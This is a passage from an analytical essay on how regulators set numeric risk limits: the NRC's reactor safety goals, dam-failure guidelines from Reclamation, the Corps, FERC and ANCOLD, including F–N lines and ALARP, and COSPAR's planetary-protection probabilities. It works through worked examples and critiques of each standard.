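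General Atomics, a reactor manufacturer, sorted accidents by how likely they were to happen during the whole US reactor programme. An accident with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year had an even chance of happening, so a plant had to withstand it without identifiable injury to the public. For accidents between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, the company called for measures to reduce the damage. It proposed research on those between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and regarded anything rarer as 99 percent certain never to happen. The size of the programme did not determine how many deaths to allow, and the company proposed two limits that differed a thousandfold. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000, a "balanced" policy allowed 100 delayed cancer deaths and an "emphasized" one allowed 0.1.

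### One serious accident in several decades

Three of the four proposals used 1 in 10,000 as a frequency per reactor-year. General Atomics tied it to the projected life of the whole US programme, while the Forum started from the interval between accidents. It wanted one as serious as Three Mile Island to happen about once in several decades across the expected number of reactors. The claim is easy to test:

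average years between accidents = 10,000 ÷ number of reactors

The Forum's claim fits the number of reactors that planners expected rather than the number they had. If "several decades" means 30 to 60 years, the formula requires between about 170 and 330 reactors. The United States had only about 70 operating in 1981, which gives one accident in 143 years. Adding the roughly 70 plants then under construction shortens the interval to about 70 years. General Atomics' proposal implied 7,000 reactor-years, or 175 reactors running for 40 years each, which gives one accident in 57 years.

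Utilities cancelled many orders, and the number of US reactors levelled off at a little over 100. With that many reactors, the Forum's limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year means about one accident a century. The Forum could have allowed 1 in 4,000 and still expected only one accident every 40 years. Because it forecast too many reactors, its limit was stricter than its own reasoning required. If the industry had grown to 500 reactors, the same limit would have allowed an accident every 20 years.

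### From the 1982 draft to the 1986 policy

The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, and published a draft policy in February 1982. The policy's two qualitative goals were that no individual near a plant should bear "a significant additional risk to life and health", and that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of generating electricity by competing methods. The Commission based its numeric goals on these, limiting the added risk of death to 0.1 percent of the risk people already faced, separately for prompt deaths and for cancer deaths.

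| | 1982 draft | 1983 trial policy | 1986 final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added risk of death | 0.1 percent of existing risk | 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Neighbours counted for prompt deaths | Within 1 mile | Within 1 mile | Within 1 mile |
| Neighbours counted for cancer deaths | Within 50 miles | Within 50 miles | Within 10 miles |
| Risk to society as low as reasonably achievable | Yes | Dropped | No |
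| Value of avoiding a dose | $1,000 per person-rem | $1,000, mainly for plants that miss an objective | No figure |
| Large-scale core melt | Below 1 in 10,000 a year | Below 1 in 10,000 a year | No figure |
| Large release | No figure | No figure | Below 1 in a million a year, for staff to examine |

In 1983 the Commission adopted a revised version of the goals for a two-year trial, during which nobody could use them in licensing or argue over them in its hearings. The Commission dropped the earlier aim of keeping risk to society as low as reasonably achievable. Once a plant met the objectives, there was no need to weigh the costs and benefits of further improvements.

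For the trial, the staff checked whether the goals would have led to the same decisions in a few past cases. Generally they would have, but the staff added that this depended on how one applied the goals and treated uncertainty, and on what else one considered. That much freedom made the test weak, since almost any past decision could have agreed with the goals.

A group of senior staff who reviewed the trial proposed the reduction from 50 miles to 10, and the Advisory Committee supported it. Suppose 10,000 people live within 10 miles of a plant and each has a 3 in a million yearly risk of dying from a cancer it causes. Another million live between 10 and 50 miles away, each with a risk of 1 in 10 million. The average risk is about 0.13 in a million over 50 miles, but 3 in a million over 10 miles, which is above the objective. The smaller circle is stricter because it excludes distant people,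 whose lower risk brings down the average. But it also excludes more than three-quarters of the expected deaths in this example, since the plant causes 0.03 a year inside the circle and 0.1 outside it. The Advisory Committee acknowledged that the objective did not measure risk to society, because it did not depend on how many people the plant affected.

In early 1986 the staff proposed that the policy no longer state the two health objectives separately, but the Commission kept them after the Advisory Committee objected. The committee was much less supportive of the cost–benefit figure, fearing that such calculations would become the main factor in safety decisions, and the Commission dropped it.

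The Commission also dropped the core-melt objective, although the Advisory Committee had asked for more attention to it the year before. Instead, it promised to pursue "reasonable assurance" that no American plant would suffer severe core damage. The Commission explained that even an accident that harmed nobody could destroy public confidence and make the industry's future unstable. Taken literally, the promise is much more ambitious than a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, which would leave a fleet of 100 reactors with a one in three chance of such an accident over 40 years. But it included no numeric limit that analysts could use to assess a plant.

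In April 1986, days before the explosion at Chernobyl, the Advisory Committee gave the figure of 1 in a million a third meaning, recommending it as the yearly ceiling on the chance of a "very large release" of radioactive material. The Commission included a version of this limit in the final policy as a guideline for the staff to examine, but did not define how large a release had to be to count. By 20 June, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) had reported that the Commission had approved the policy, which it issued in August.

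### Deriving the health objectives

The two percentages that survived are known as the quantitative health objectives. Turning them into probabilities takes only the national death rates. In the early 1980s, accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year and cancer about 2 in 1,000:

prompt death: 0.001 × 5 in 10,000 = 5 in 10 million a year

cancer death: 0.001 × 2 in 1,000 = 2 in a million a year

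The first goal applies to an average person within a mile of the plant's boundary, and the second to the population within 10 miles. If nobody lives within a mile, analysts must assume that someone does.

To compare a plant with the first objective, an analyst multiplies the frequency of each accident by the chance that it would kill this average neighbour, and adds up the results. Suppose a plant has only one dangerous accident, a melted core followed by an early failure of the containment building. If the core melts once in 10,000 years, the containment fails in one melt out of ten, and such a failure kills 3 percent of the people within a mile, then the risk is

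0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 3 in 10 million a year

which meets the objective. It would also meet it if the core melted ten times as often and the containment were ten times as reliable. The health objectives alone therefore place no limit on core damage, which is why the loss of the separate core-melt number mattered.

Counting deaths cannot show whether a plant meets the cancer objective. If 100,000 people live within 10 miles, cancer kills about 200 of them every year, and the objective allows the plant to add 0.2. No survey could detect that one extra death every five years among a thousand others. Compliance can therefore only be calculated, and in 1986 the NRC had used the necessary methods for little more than a decade, since its Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The Commission warned that using mean estimates did not remove the need to understand the uncertainties, many of which came from having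 so little experience of severe accidents.

### Objections to the comparison

The 0.1 percent figure was a judgement about what share is comfortably small. The death rates don't explain why it should be 0.1 percent rather than 1 percent or 0.01 percent. The Commission argued that at this level people living or working near a plant would have "no special concern" about it, and added that a risk above 0.1 percent would not necessarily be significant. Much the same argument could have been made for 0.5 percent.

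The second goal, the comparison with other ways of generating electricity, does not produce the 0.1 percent figure either. For the 100,000 people in the example, the objective allows 0.2 cancer deaths a year, whereas the Advisory Committee attributed at least 10 deaths to a similar amount of electricity from coal. Counting people beyond 10 miles would narrow the gap by an amount that depends on the site. Committee members disagreed over whether nuclear power should have to be safer than its competitors or only comparably safe.

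The method also ties the permitted risk to statistics unrelated to reactors. Americans were about four times as likely to die of cancer as in an accident, so a plant is allowed to cause four times as much risk of cancer death as of prompt death. The Advisory Committee had proposed a similar ratio, five to one, but chose it deliberately because it judged early deaths to be worse. Under the percentages, if road deaths doubled, reactors could pose more risk and still meet the objective.

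Another difficulty is that people take many everyday risks for their own benefit. A driver risks a crash to get to work sooner, while a reactor's neighbours bear a risk so that a whole region can have electricity. Keeping the added risk to 0.1 percent partly answers this objection. HSE's limit for the public is ten times lower than its limit for workers. If an imposed risk counts ten times as much as an accepted one, the reactor adds the equivalent of 1 percent to its neighbours' accident risk, which is still modest. This answer is weaker when there are many sources of risk. A thousand industries that each added 0.1 percent would double the risk of accidental death, and the policy has no rule like COSPAR's for dividing up the total.

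The Commission left sabotage out of the goals because it saw "no basis for measuring" the risk, and said it intended to do everything necessary to keep that risk very low. This was a fair reason not to invent a probability, but it means a plant's calculated risk is lower than its real risk by an unknown amount. Analysts compare this incomplete figure with a national death rate that includes every kind of accident. The Advisory Committee had treated sabotage as one of the reasons to doubt any very low estimate of core damage.

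Difficulty of measurement is a weaker reason for leaving lost land out of the safety goals. General Atomics had already set a limit on property damage that allowed a $300 million accident once in 100,000 reactor-years and required costlier accidents to be proportionately rarer. It based these figures on what insurers were then willing to cover. The Advisory Committee had proposed spending up to $2 to avoid each dollar of expected economic loss. Either approach could have served as a starting point, at least for losses with a market price. Chernobyl killed about 30 plant staff and emergency workers within months, while more than 100,000 residents had to leave their homes that year. An objective that counts only prompt deaths among neighbours would have captured almost none of this harm, and the cancer objective does not count the loss of a town.

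Two of the commissioners who approved the policy, James Asselstine and Frederick Bernthal, published separate views with it. Asselstine wanted a requirement that containment buildings fail in fewer than 1 in 100 severe core damage accidents. Opponents argued that nobody understood melted cores well enough to set such a figure. Asselstine replied that comparing a plant with the health objectives required the same analysis, so any uncertainty that ruled out his requirement would rule out that comparison too. He also thought the goals reflected the level of safety existing plants had apparently already achieved, and he wanted the next generation to be substantially safer.

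Bernthal pointed out that a reactor in New York's Central Park could meet the health objectives, because they limit the risk to an average neighbour regardless of how many neighbours there are. He wanted the Commission to state how often the whole country should expect an accident, and suggested no more than one accident with severe core damage in 100 years and one with substantial damage outside the plant in 1,000 years. With about 100 reactors operating, the first limit equals 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. His colleagues had just removed that figure and would endorse it as a benchmark four years later.

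## How dam-failure criteria were drawn from deaths and frequencies

Unlike American reactor regulators, who worked down from ordinary death rates to a permitted risk, dam engineers started with a rule that contained no probability. They sized the spillway of a major dam to pass the "probable maximum flood", the largest flood that the weather and terrain of a river basin could reasonably produce. To estimate it, hydrologists take the heaviest rainstorm they think possible there, add unfavourable conditions such as soaked ground or melting snow, and calculate how fast the water would reach the reservoir.

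Despite its name, the probable maximum flood has no stated probability. Its probability may differ greatly between basins, so two dams that both meet the requirement to pass it can pose quite different risks. The requirement also covers only this extreme flood. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Guidelines for Achieving Public Protection in Dam Safety Decisionmaking* (2003) warn that enlarging a spillway to pass the probable maximum flood may increase the risk to the public in smaller, more frequent floods.

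The size of the possible disaster made little difference either. In the late 1970s officials sorted dams into high, significant and low hazard. According to FERC's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016), they treated a dam that might kill a couple of people in the same way as one that might kill several thousand. (FERC is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the safety of non-federal hydropower dams in the United States.)

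Teton Dam in Idaho failed on 5 June 1976, while its reservoir was filling for the first time, and the water killed 11 people. There was no extreme flood, so a bigger spillway would not have saved it. Tests before construction had shown that the fractured rock under the dam would absorb a lot of grout, the cement mixture that engineers inject to seal cracks. To use less grout, the designers dug out the worst rock near the surface and filled the steep-sided trenches with compacted soil. This put easily eroded soil directly against open cracks, according to the Bureau of Reclamation, which owned the dam. The trenches resembled a type the Bureau had built many times, and nobody immediately saw the danger.

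After Teton and several other failures, Congress passed the Reclamation Safety of Dams Act of 1978, which authorized the Secretary of the Interior to make whatever modifications he judged "reasonably required" but did not define "reasonably". In 1979 a committee of federal agencies recommended that the agencies develop risk analysis for dams, but the Bureau did not use numerical guidelines until the 1990s, by which time other countries had some it could borrow.

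### The British limits and the Australian line

The limit on individual risk came from Britain. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) first suggested yearly limits of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public in its work on nuclear power stations, and it chose the factor of ten between them by judgement. According to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, HSE later extended its nuclear framework to all hazards, and the broader framework had to address "societal concerns" as well as individual risks.

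For societal risk, regulators draw a line on the F–N graph, which shows how often accidents kill N or more people, and compare the hazard's curve with it. They define the line on logarithmic scales by its slope and an anchor point, usually the highest frequency allowed for accidents that kill one or more people. With a slope of −1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and with a slope of −2, which the Netherlands adopted for its chemical industry, a hundred times rarer. Some authorities add a cut-off, a frequency at which the line stops falling and runs flat.

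The Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD), an association of dam owners and engineers, published such a line for dams in 1994 and revised it in 2003. The state dam regulator in New South Wales published a similar one in 2006.

| | Anchor: 1 or more deaths | Slope | Cut-off | Limit for the person most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCOLD 1994, existing dams | 1 in 1,000 a year | −1 | 1 in a million | – |
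| ANCOLD 2003, existing dams | 1 in 1,000 | −1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| ANCOLD 2003, new or greatly enlarged dams | 1 in 10,000 | −1 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| New South Wales 2006, existing dams | 1 in 1,000 | −1 | Case-by-case review below 1 in a million if over 1,000 might die | 1 in 10,000 |
| New South Wales 2006, new dams | 1 in 10,000 | −1 | – | 1 in 100,000 |

ANCOLD's starting point is stricter than the British one. HSE's limit for industrial sites is 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people. A line of slope −1 through that point would begin at 1 in 100 a year for a single death. ANCOLD's line for existing dams begins at a tenth of that frequency, and its line for new dams begins at a hundredth.

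The standard is easier for existing dams because engineers can only improve them so far. In a passage that the Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019) reproduces, ANCOLD explained that many date from a time of "very poor technology" and cannot practicably be brought up to the level of a well-designed modern dam. People living below an existing dam may therefore face ten times the risk only because it was built before the standard existed.

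On a line with a slope of −1, frequency multiplied by deaths is the same at every point, as Høj notes in *F-N Criterion lines*. With ANCOLD's anchor for existing dams, that value is 0.001 deaths a year. A slope of −1 therefore gives no extra weight to deaths that happen together, but the usual argument for sloping lines is that people react more strongly to such deaths. The Bureau of Reclamation repeated this argument in 2011, noting that more than 100 Americans may die on the roads in a day without most people hearing of it, while an airliner crash that killed as many would be international news. To reflect that reaction, regulators need a slope steeper than −1, like the Dutch one, or a weighting like the one the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed in 1980 for early deaths.

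### Reclamation's two numbers

The Bureau of Reclamation issued its first interim guidelines on 4 April 1997 to find weaknesses in its dams more systematically and to spend its repair money where it would reduce risk most. The guidelines set two tests, called Tier 1 and Tier 2 until a light revision in 2003 renamed them. One test compares the expected number of deaths a year with two thresholds, and the other compares the yearly probability of failure with 1 in 10,000.

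In the Bureau of Reclamation's 2003 version, an estimate above 0.01 expected deaths a year justified "expedited" action, and staff had 90 days to finish any reassessment. Between 0.01 and 0.001, the Bureau would typically reduce the risk within seven years of deciding to do so. Below 0.001, the case for action weakened. The Bureau used the failure-probability test to protect small communities. If a failure would kill only two people, a limit of 0.001 expected deaths a year would allow a 1 in 2,000 chance of failure each year, which could add significantly to the risks those two people already face.

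One of the Bureau of Reclamation's three main reasons for choosing 1 in 10,000 is the record of past failures. J. L. Von Thun, an engineer at the Bureau, calculated in 1985 that American dams of all kinds had failed at a rate of 1.4 in 10,000 per dam-year. A Stanford thesis from the same year put the rate at 2.6 in 10,000, or 1.1 in 10,000 for dams that had survived their first five years. Two studies from 1998 found a rate of about 0.8 in 10,000 for dams past their fifth year. The Bureau reasoned that its dams should fail less often than dams had before modern safety programmes, and that an estimated failure probability above the old rate was a strong reason to act.

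These figures support the guideline's order of magnitude but little more. The data include dams built without an engineer's design, and small earth dams in the eastern states dominate the average. The Bureau's own record of one failure in 10,300 dam-years matches the guideline almost exactly, but a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. The standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,850.

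Basing standards on past risks also raises a moral objection. FERC quotes the risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff, who argued that when people never chose those risks, this means "enshrining the injustices of the past in prescriptions of the future". The Bureau's argument partly avoids the objection because it treats the old failure rate as something to improve on. But a dam that only just met the guideline would be about as dangerous as the average dam of the period before Teton.

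The Bureau's next reason is that other organizations use the same number, including HSE, ANCOLD, New South Wales and the Canadian Dam Association. These limits are largely copies of one judgement, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had been chosen independently. New South Wales cited ANCOLD and HSE, and FERC says dam guidelines in general rest on the work of those two. The Bureau also says its guideline roughly matches thresholds in commercial aviation and nuclear power, though it admits that documentation of these is "extremely difficult to find". The guideline is the same number as the American benchmark for nuclear core damage, though the harms differ. The aviation limit is about 33 times stricter over a year's flying.

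The third reason is a comparison with the risk of dying from any cause. In 2019 about 2.85 million of America's 328 million residents died, or roughly 9 in 1,000. That is 90 times the guideline, so the Bureau of Reclamation concludes that living below a dam that meets it adds comparatively little risk. But old people account for most of those deaths. An American child of about ten has a yearly risk of death not far above 1 in 10,000, and a dam at the guideline would nearly double that risk if its failure were certain to kill the child.

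Most people in the path of a dam failure survive, so the actual added risk is much smaller. If 3 percent die, the average resident below a dam that just meets the guideline runs a risk of 3 in a million a year. Even that is six times what the NRC's objective allows a reactor to add to its neighbours' risk of prompt death. The limits differ because the NRC took 0.1 percent of the risk of accidental death, while the Bureau took about 1 percent of the far larger risk of death from all causes.

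The Bureau also considered cost. It says that costs rise dramatically with each tenfold reduction in the threshold, and that at some point the extra safety is inconsequential. It gives no calculation showing that this point is near 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 30,000.

In 2011 the Bureau made several changes:

- It dropped the 0.01 threshold. Several dams had first estimates above it that fell substantially when engineers studied them in more detail. This is likely to happen whenever staff single out the highest of many rough estimates, since some will be high only by mistake. The same process gives no second look to dams whose first estimates were too low.
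- It began to compare a dam's total expected deaths with 0.001. Until then it had compared the deaths from floods, from earthquakes and from normal operation separately, so a dam could have nearly 0.003 expected deaths a year and stay below the threshold in each category.
- It introduced a special procedure for dams that are very unlikely to fail but could kill more than 1,000 people.

The 2022 revision kept both numbers and redrew the chart. The old chart had overlapping lines that confused readers. The new one has a single line, which falls with a slope of −1 between 10 and 1,000 deaths and is flat on either side. The Bureau of Reclamation now says that the exact slope, and the point where the line starts to fall, matter less than the principle of holding dams that could cause mass casualties to a higher standard. The Bureau could defend a line several times higher or lower with much the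 same argument.

### The Corps of Engineers and FERC

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which runs many of the country's flood-control dams, adopted its guidelines in a 2014 regulation. FERC's are in version 4.1 of its guidelines, dated March 2016. The Bureau still cited both documents when it revised its own guidelines in 2022.

| | Reclamation 2022 | Corps 2014 | FERC 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual risk | Failure probability of 1 in 10,000 stands in for it | 1 in 10,000 for the person most at risk | 1 in 10,000 for the person most at risk, and for failure itself |
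| Expected deaths a year | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| F–N line | None | From 1 in 1,000 at one death, slope −1 | Same as the Corps |
| Very rare failures that could kill 1,000 or more | Line runs flat at 1 in a million | Special review | Special review |
| Risk above the line | "Increasing justification" to act | Unacceptable, except in extraordinary circumstances | Same as the Corps |

All three count only the deaths that the dam's failure adds. If a flood would have killed 20 people anyway and the failure raises the toll to 50, they count 30. The Corps and FERC also estimate the deaths that a dam may cause when it works as designed but its operators have to release a great deal of water. FERC sets no limit on these deaths.

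Although the last row uses the word "unacceptable," the Corps treats its numbers as guidelines rather than legal limits, and FERC warns owners not to use its own as rigid criteria for calling a dam safe or unsafe. FERC does go further than the Bureau in wanting owners to bring an unacceptable risk down to the line regardless of cost, except in extraordinary circumstances.

### One dam under two tests

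The agencies can disagree about the same dam even though their numbers match. Suppose a dam can fail in two ways. Water seeping through it may slowly wash out the soil inside, with enough warning that only 10 people die. Or an earthquake may break it suddenly and kill 100.

| Failure mode | Yearly probability | Deaths | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal erosion | 5 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.0005 |
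| Earthquake | 8 in a million | 100 | 0.0008 |
| Total | 5.8 in 100,000 | – | 0.0013 |

The total failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, but the expected deaths, at 0.0013, are above 0.001. The dam therefore exceeds the Bureau of Reclamation's guideline, even though neither failure mode does so alone. The Bureau's *Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011) warn about this possibility. The dam would have met the guideline under the 2003 version, which assessed earthquakes and normal operation separately.

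The F–N test gives the opposite result, because the dam's curve stays below the line everywhere. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, the limit is 1 in 100,000 per year and the dam's frequency is 0.8 in 100,000. For accidents that kill 10 or more, the limit is 10 in 100,000 per year and the dam's frequency, with both failure modes combined, is 5.8 in 100,000.

With these numbers, a dam that passes the expected-deaths test always passes the F–N test, but not always the reverse. If accidents that kill at least N people happen with frequency F, they contribute at least F × N expected deaths a year. When total expected deaths are below 0.001 a year, F × N must also be below 0.001 for every N, so the curve lies below the line. But suppose a dam has a total failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and a range of possible accidents whose frequencies follow the line all the way to 1,000 deaths.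 It would meet the F–N criterion with about 0.0056 expected deaths a year, more than five times the limit in the other guideline.

The Corps and FERC apply both tests, so in theory the F–N line doesn't make their criteria any stricter. In a Bureau of Reclamation example, a dam with three failure modes exceeds both criteria. Its expected deaths are 20 times the guideline, but its F–N curve is at most about 13 times the line. The F–N line does add information, because the two-mode dam's average of 22 deaths per failure doesn't describe either of its possible failures. The Corps uses the F–N curve for this reason, while the Bureau finds that decision-makers understand separate points for each failure mode more easily.

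### Whether the line ranks options consistently

Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that these lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. A dam owner choosing between two repairs could run into both problems. In the example below, each repair leaves a different risk, and neither changes the dam's earthquake risk.

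| | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk left by the repair | 100 deaths, 9 in a million a year | 10 deaths, 8 in 100,000 a year |
| Closest approach to the F–N line | 90 percent of the limit | 80 percent |
| Closest approach once the earthquake risk is added (10 deaths, 4 in 100,000 a year) | 90 percent | 120 percent |
| Expected deaths a year without the earthquake risk | 0.0009 | 0.0008 |
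| Expected deaths a year with it | 0.0013 | 0.0012 |

Repair B looks better than repair A until the analyst includes the earthquake. B then exceeds the limit and A does not, although the earthquake is equally likely and equally deadly under either repair. The ranking reverses because an F–N test depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the limit line or rises furthest above it. The earthquake raises B's curve at that point, but it raises A's curve where it was far enough below the line to stay under it. Expected deaths are 0.0001 lower with B whether or not the earthquake is included.

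Evans and Verlander would choose the option with the lowest expected disutility, meaning the average harm from accidents. An agency that especially dreads large disasters could give them more weight in that average. The ranking of options would then reflect a preference the agency had stated openly, and a risk common to every option could not change it. This is a convincing argument for comparing repairs by their average harm. It is less useful for judging whether a dam is safe enough in the first place, because someone still has to decide how much average harm is too much. The Bureau's figure of 0.001 is one such decision, and it weights every death equally.

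### Where the line should stop falling

The sharpest differences concern dams that could kill thousands of people. For a dam that threatens 10,000 lives, the permitted failure probability depends almost entirely on the cut-off:

| Rule | Permitted yearly probability | Expected deaths a year at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reclamation 2003, no cut-off | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 |
| ANCOLD 1994 and Reclamation 2022 | 1 in a million | 0.01 |
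| ANCOLD 2003, existing dams | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |

ANCOLD acknowledged that its cut-offs were "without precedent". It described them as the lowest risks that it judged anyone could realistically assure with current technology and methods of estimation. ANCOLD said that if owners of old dams could not accept a cut-off, they would have to abandon the dams, and that the dams benefit society too much to be abandoned.

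That argument combines two claims. The first, that engineers cannot practicably make an old dam as safe as a good modern one, is a reason to tolerate the remaining risk if the benefits are large enough. The second, that engineers cannot estimate such low probabilities, is a much weaker reason. If nobody can tell whether a dam's failure probability is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million, the people living below it gain nothing from a rule that treats the difference as unimportant, and the uncertainty could just as well justify extra safety features.

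The Bureau of Reclamation tried doing without a cut-off. Its 2003 chart extended down to 1 in a trillion, and staff ended up extrapolating flood and earthquake records far beyond the point where the results meant anything, which the Bureau puts at about 1 in a million a year. In 2011 it ended the sloping line there but declined to set a probability below which managers need not consider improvements. It also rejected a maximum number of deaths, since this could force it to give up extremely valuable dams however unlikely they were to fail. For dams that were very unlikely to fail but could kill many people, managers were to weigh costs and remaining risks case by case and, if the stakes were high, involve the public. New South Wales had already taken this approach, and the Corps and FERC also use it. FERC says it will look critically at how much confidence the estimates deserve, and it expects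 such dams to comply fully with its essential engineering guidelines.

In 2022 the Bureau of Reclamation drew the flat line after all, arguing that without it, dams with an annual failure probability below 1 in a million would compete for money with dams that are much more likely to fail and easier to fix. But failure probability is the wrong basis for deciding which dams to repair first. A dam with a 1 in a million chance each year of killing 10,000 people accounts for 0.01 expected deaths a year, ten times as many as a dam with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10. The second dam should be repaired first only if that would prevent more expected deaths per dollar. It may often do so, but that depends on the cost of each repair, which the chart does not show. The Bureau partly compensates by expecting its staff to look harder for practicable improvements as the possible death toll rises.

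### Below the line

A dam below the line must still meet the ALARP rule that its risk be "as low as reasonably practicable". ANCOLD, following HSE, compares the cost of preventing one death with the value the government places on preventing it. Just below the limit, an owner can refuse an improvement only if its cost per death prevented is more than about ten times that value. Near the bottom of the tolerable range, where the risk is a hundred times lower, the factor falls to about three. FERC reprints these ratios with a value of about $10 million per death prevented. It recommends that owners calculate the ratio but does not require them to meet a particular one.

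Suppose a dam is just below the line, with 0.0008 expected deaths a year, and a $2 million drain would prevent 0.0006 of them. Over 50 years the drain would prevent 0.03 deaths, at $67 million each. The ratio is 6.7, which is a "moderate" justification in FERC's table. If the same reduction required a $30 million spillway, each death prevented would cost $1 billion and the justification would be "poor". Counting the property damage prevented could improve either figure.

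By the same arithmetic, a dam exactly at the line will cause 0.05 expected deaths in 50 years. Even at ten times $10 million per death, removing that risk would be worth only $5 million. Major work on a dam usually costs far more, so under ALARP alone, saving lives will seldom justify it once the dam is below the line. Above the line, FERC wants the work done regardless of cost. A small change in an estimate near the line can therefore determine whether an owner pays for major work or spends almost nothing.

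FERC allows other considerations to outweigh the ratio. It says that where public concern is high, an owner would normally have to reduce the risk to at least two orders of magnitude below the line. Its examples include dams that could kill more than 100 people, dams just upstream of a nursing home or prison, and places where residents do not trust the owner. For these dams, the effective standard may be closer to 0.00001 expected deaths a year than to 0.001. However, FERC will normally accept full compliance with its engineering guidelines as proof of adequate long-term safety, so the older approach of designing to a standard is still used alongside the numeric limits.

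The Bureau of Reclamation applies ALARP more loosely. After a team decides how to address a dam's main risks, it reviews the dam again for "low-hanging fruit". Rebuilding a whole spillway to reduce a failure probability from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million would not qualify. The Bureau says American law has not settled how ALARP affects claims against the federal government, so each agency has had to interpret the term itself. The Bureau also forbids designers from using a low risk estimate to justify omitting a standard safety feature to save money.

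### Above the line

The founders of the Bureau of Reclamation's system wanted the line to mark a gradual change, with dams just below it almost as strong candidates for repair as dams just above. They warned their successors not to treat it as a strict rule. By 2011, according to the Bureau, staff were nevertheless recommending action if the average estimate fell above the line and none if it fell below, and they set priorities by sorting the estimates in a spreadsheet. This ignored the differences between the teams and methods behind the estimates.

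Since then, each team has had to write a case that explains the estimate, the condition of the dam and the recommended action together. Managers also give each dam a priority from 1 to 5. A dam with a very high but doubtful estimate can rank below one with a lower, well-supported estimate, and the first step for the doubtful one is usually to investigate it. This prevents false precision, but it also makes the estimate easier to dismiss, because a team that expects no trouble can argue for leaving the dam alone.

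While a dam waits for repair, its owner can take interim measures to reduce the risk. The Bureau of Reclamation lists these in rough order of cost, from informing the public and rehearsing evacuations to monitoring the dam more closely, stockpiling repair materials and keeping the reservoir lower. A lower reservoir reduces both the chance of failure and the damage it would do, but leaves less water for farms and towns. None of these measures has to bring the dam below the risk limit. The risk also accumulates during the wait, so a dam with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 a year has about a 0.7 percent chance of failing during the seven years that the 2003 guidelines typically allowed for repairs.

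Repairs can be dangerous because contractors may have to lower the top of the dam or block its spillway temporarily. Suppose a repair would cut the failure probability from 1 in 5,000 a year to 1 in 50,000. This would lower the chance of failure over 50 years by about 0.9 percentage points. If the dam had a 1 percent chance of failing during the work, the repair would do more harm than good. The Bureau of Reclamation tells staff to count this risk when they choose a method and a season for the work, but not to use it as an excuse for doing nothing.

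When the Bureau rebuilds a dam, it generally aims for a tenth of the guideline values. More people may move in downstream, and later studies may raise the estimates of floods or earthquakes, so a dam that just met the guideline could soon exceed it again. If the last tenfold reduction would more than double the cost, the Bureau may accept a smaller reduction and spend the money on another dam.

FERC does not own the dams it regulates, so it has to persuade or compel the owners to pay for making them safer. It may give an owner who is short of money more time, but it does not accept lack of money as a reason not to reduce the risk. The exception for "extraordinary circumstances" covers dams whose special benefits to society outweigh a risk that would otherwise be unacceptable. FERC adds that such cases often arise because there is no feasible way to make the dam safer.

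## Why planetary protection largely gave up calculated probabilities

Planetary protection moved from calculated probabilities toward rules, the opposite of the change in dam engineering. In 1984 COSPAR dropped its limit of 1 in 1,000 on the probability of contamination as the guiding criterion, largely because nobody could defend a value for the probability that microbes would grow on another world, which was one factor in the calculation.

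Engineers had some evidence for the other factors from laboratory tests and the record of real spacecraft. For growth, according to the National Research Council, there was "little scientific basis", and estimates for Mars varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978. If one spacecraft may use the whole total of 1 in 1,000 and every other factor equals 1, then

permitted organisms = 0.001 ÷ probability of growth

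The last three values below come from a committee that advised NASA in 1978, which gave them as upper limits.

| Probability of growth | Who used it | Permitted organisms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jaffe, 1962 (growth "nearly certain") | 0.001 |
| 1 in 100 | Sagan and Coleman, 1965 | 0.1 |
| 1 in a million | NASA, for Viking | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1978 committee, polar caps | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1978 committee, below the surface elsewhere | 100,000 |
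| 1 in 10 billion | 1978 committee, at the surface elsewhere | 10 million |

If the permitted number of live organisms per spacecraft is 0.001, only one spacecraft in 1,000 may carry a single live organism. If it is ten million, a lander with 300,000 spores, as clean as Viking was before its heat treatment, could fly without heating. For spores buried inside materials, that difference of ten orders of magnitude means about 50 more hours of heating at 125°C. Engineers could not design a spacecraft around a requirement that varied this much with expert opinion.

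### The 1978 values and the 1984 categories

After Viking, NASA asked the National Research Council for a comprehensive evaluation of whether microbes from Earth could grow on Mars. The Council's committee compared the known limits of life with conditions in three places: the top six centimetres of ground outside the polar regions, the ground below that, and the polar caps. Viking had found signs of strong oxidants in the soil, which made growth there look unlikely. It had revealed little about the caps, where liquid water might exist at certain seasons or times of day, so the committee allowed a probability of growth 1,000 times higher there than at the surface elsewhere.

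The committee thought the chance of growth was exceedingly low but not zero. It gave numbers only because COSPAR's policy required them, and it recommended them "reluctantly" and for "these purposes alone". No mission to Mars flew under these values. NASA began looking for ways to rely less on mathematical models, and in 1982 it proposed a different system, which COSPAR adopted in 1984.

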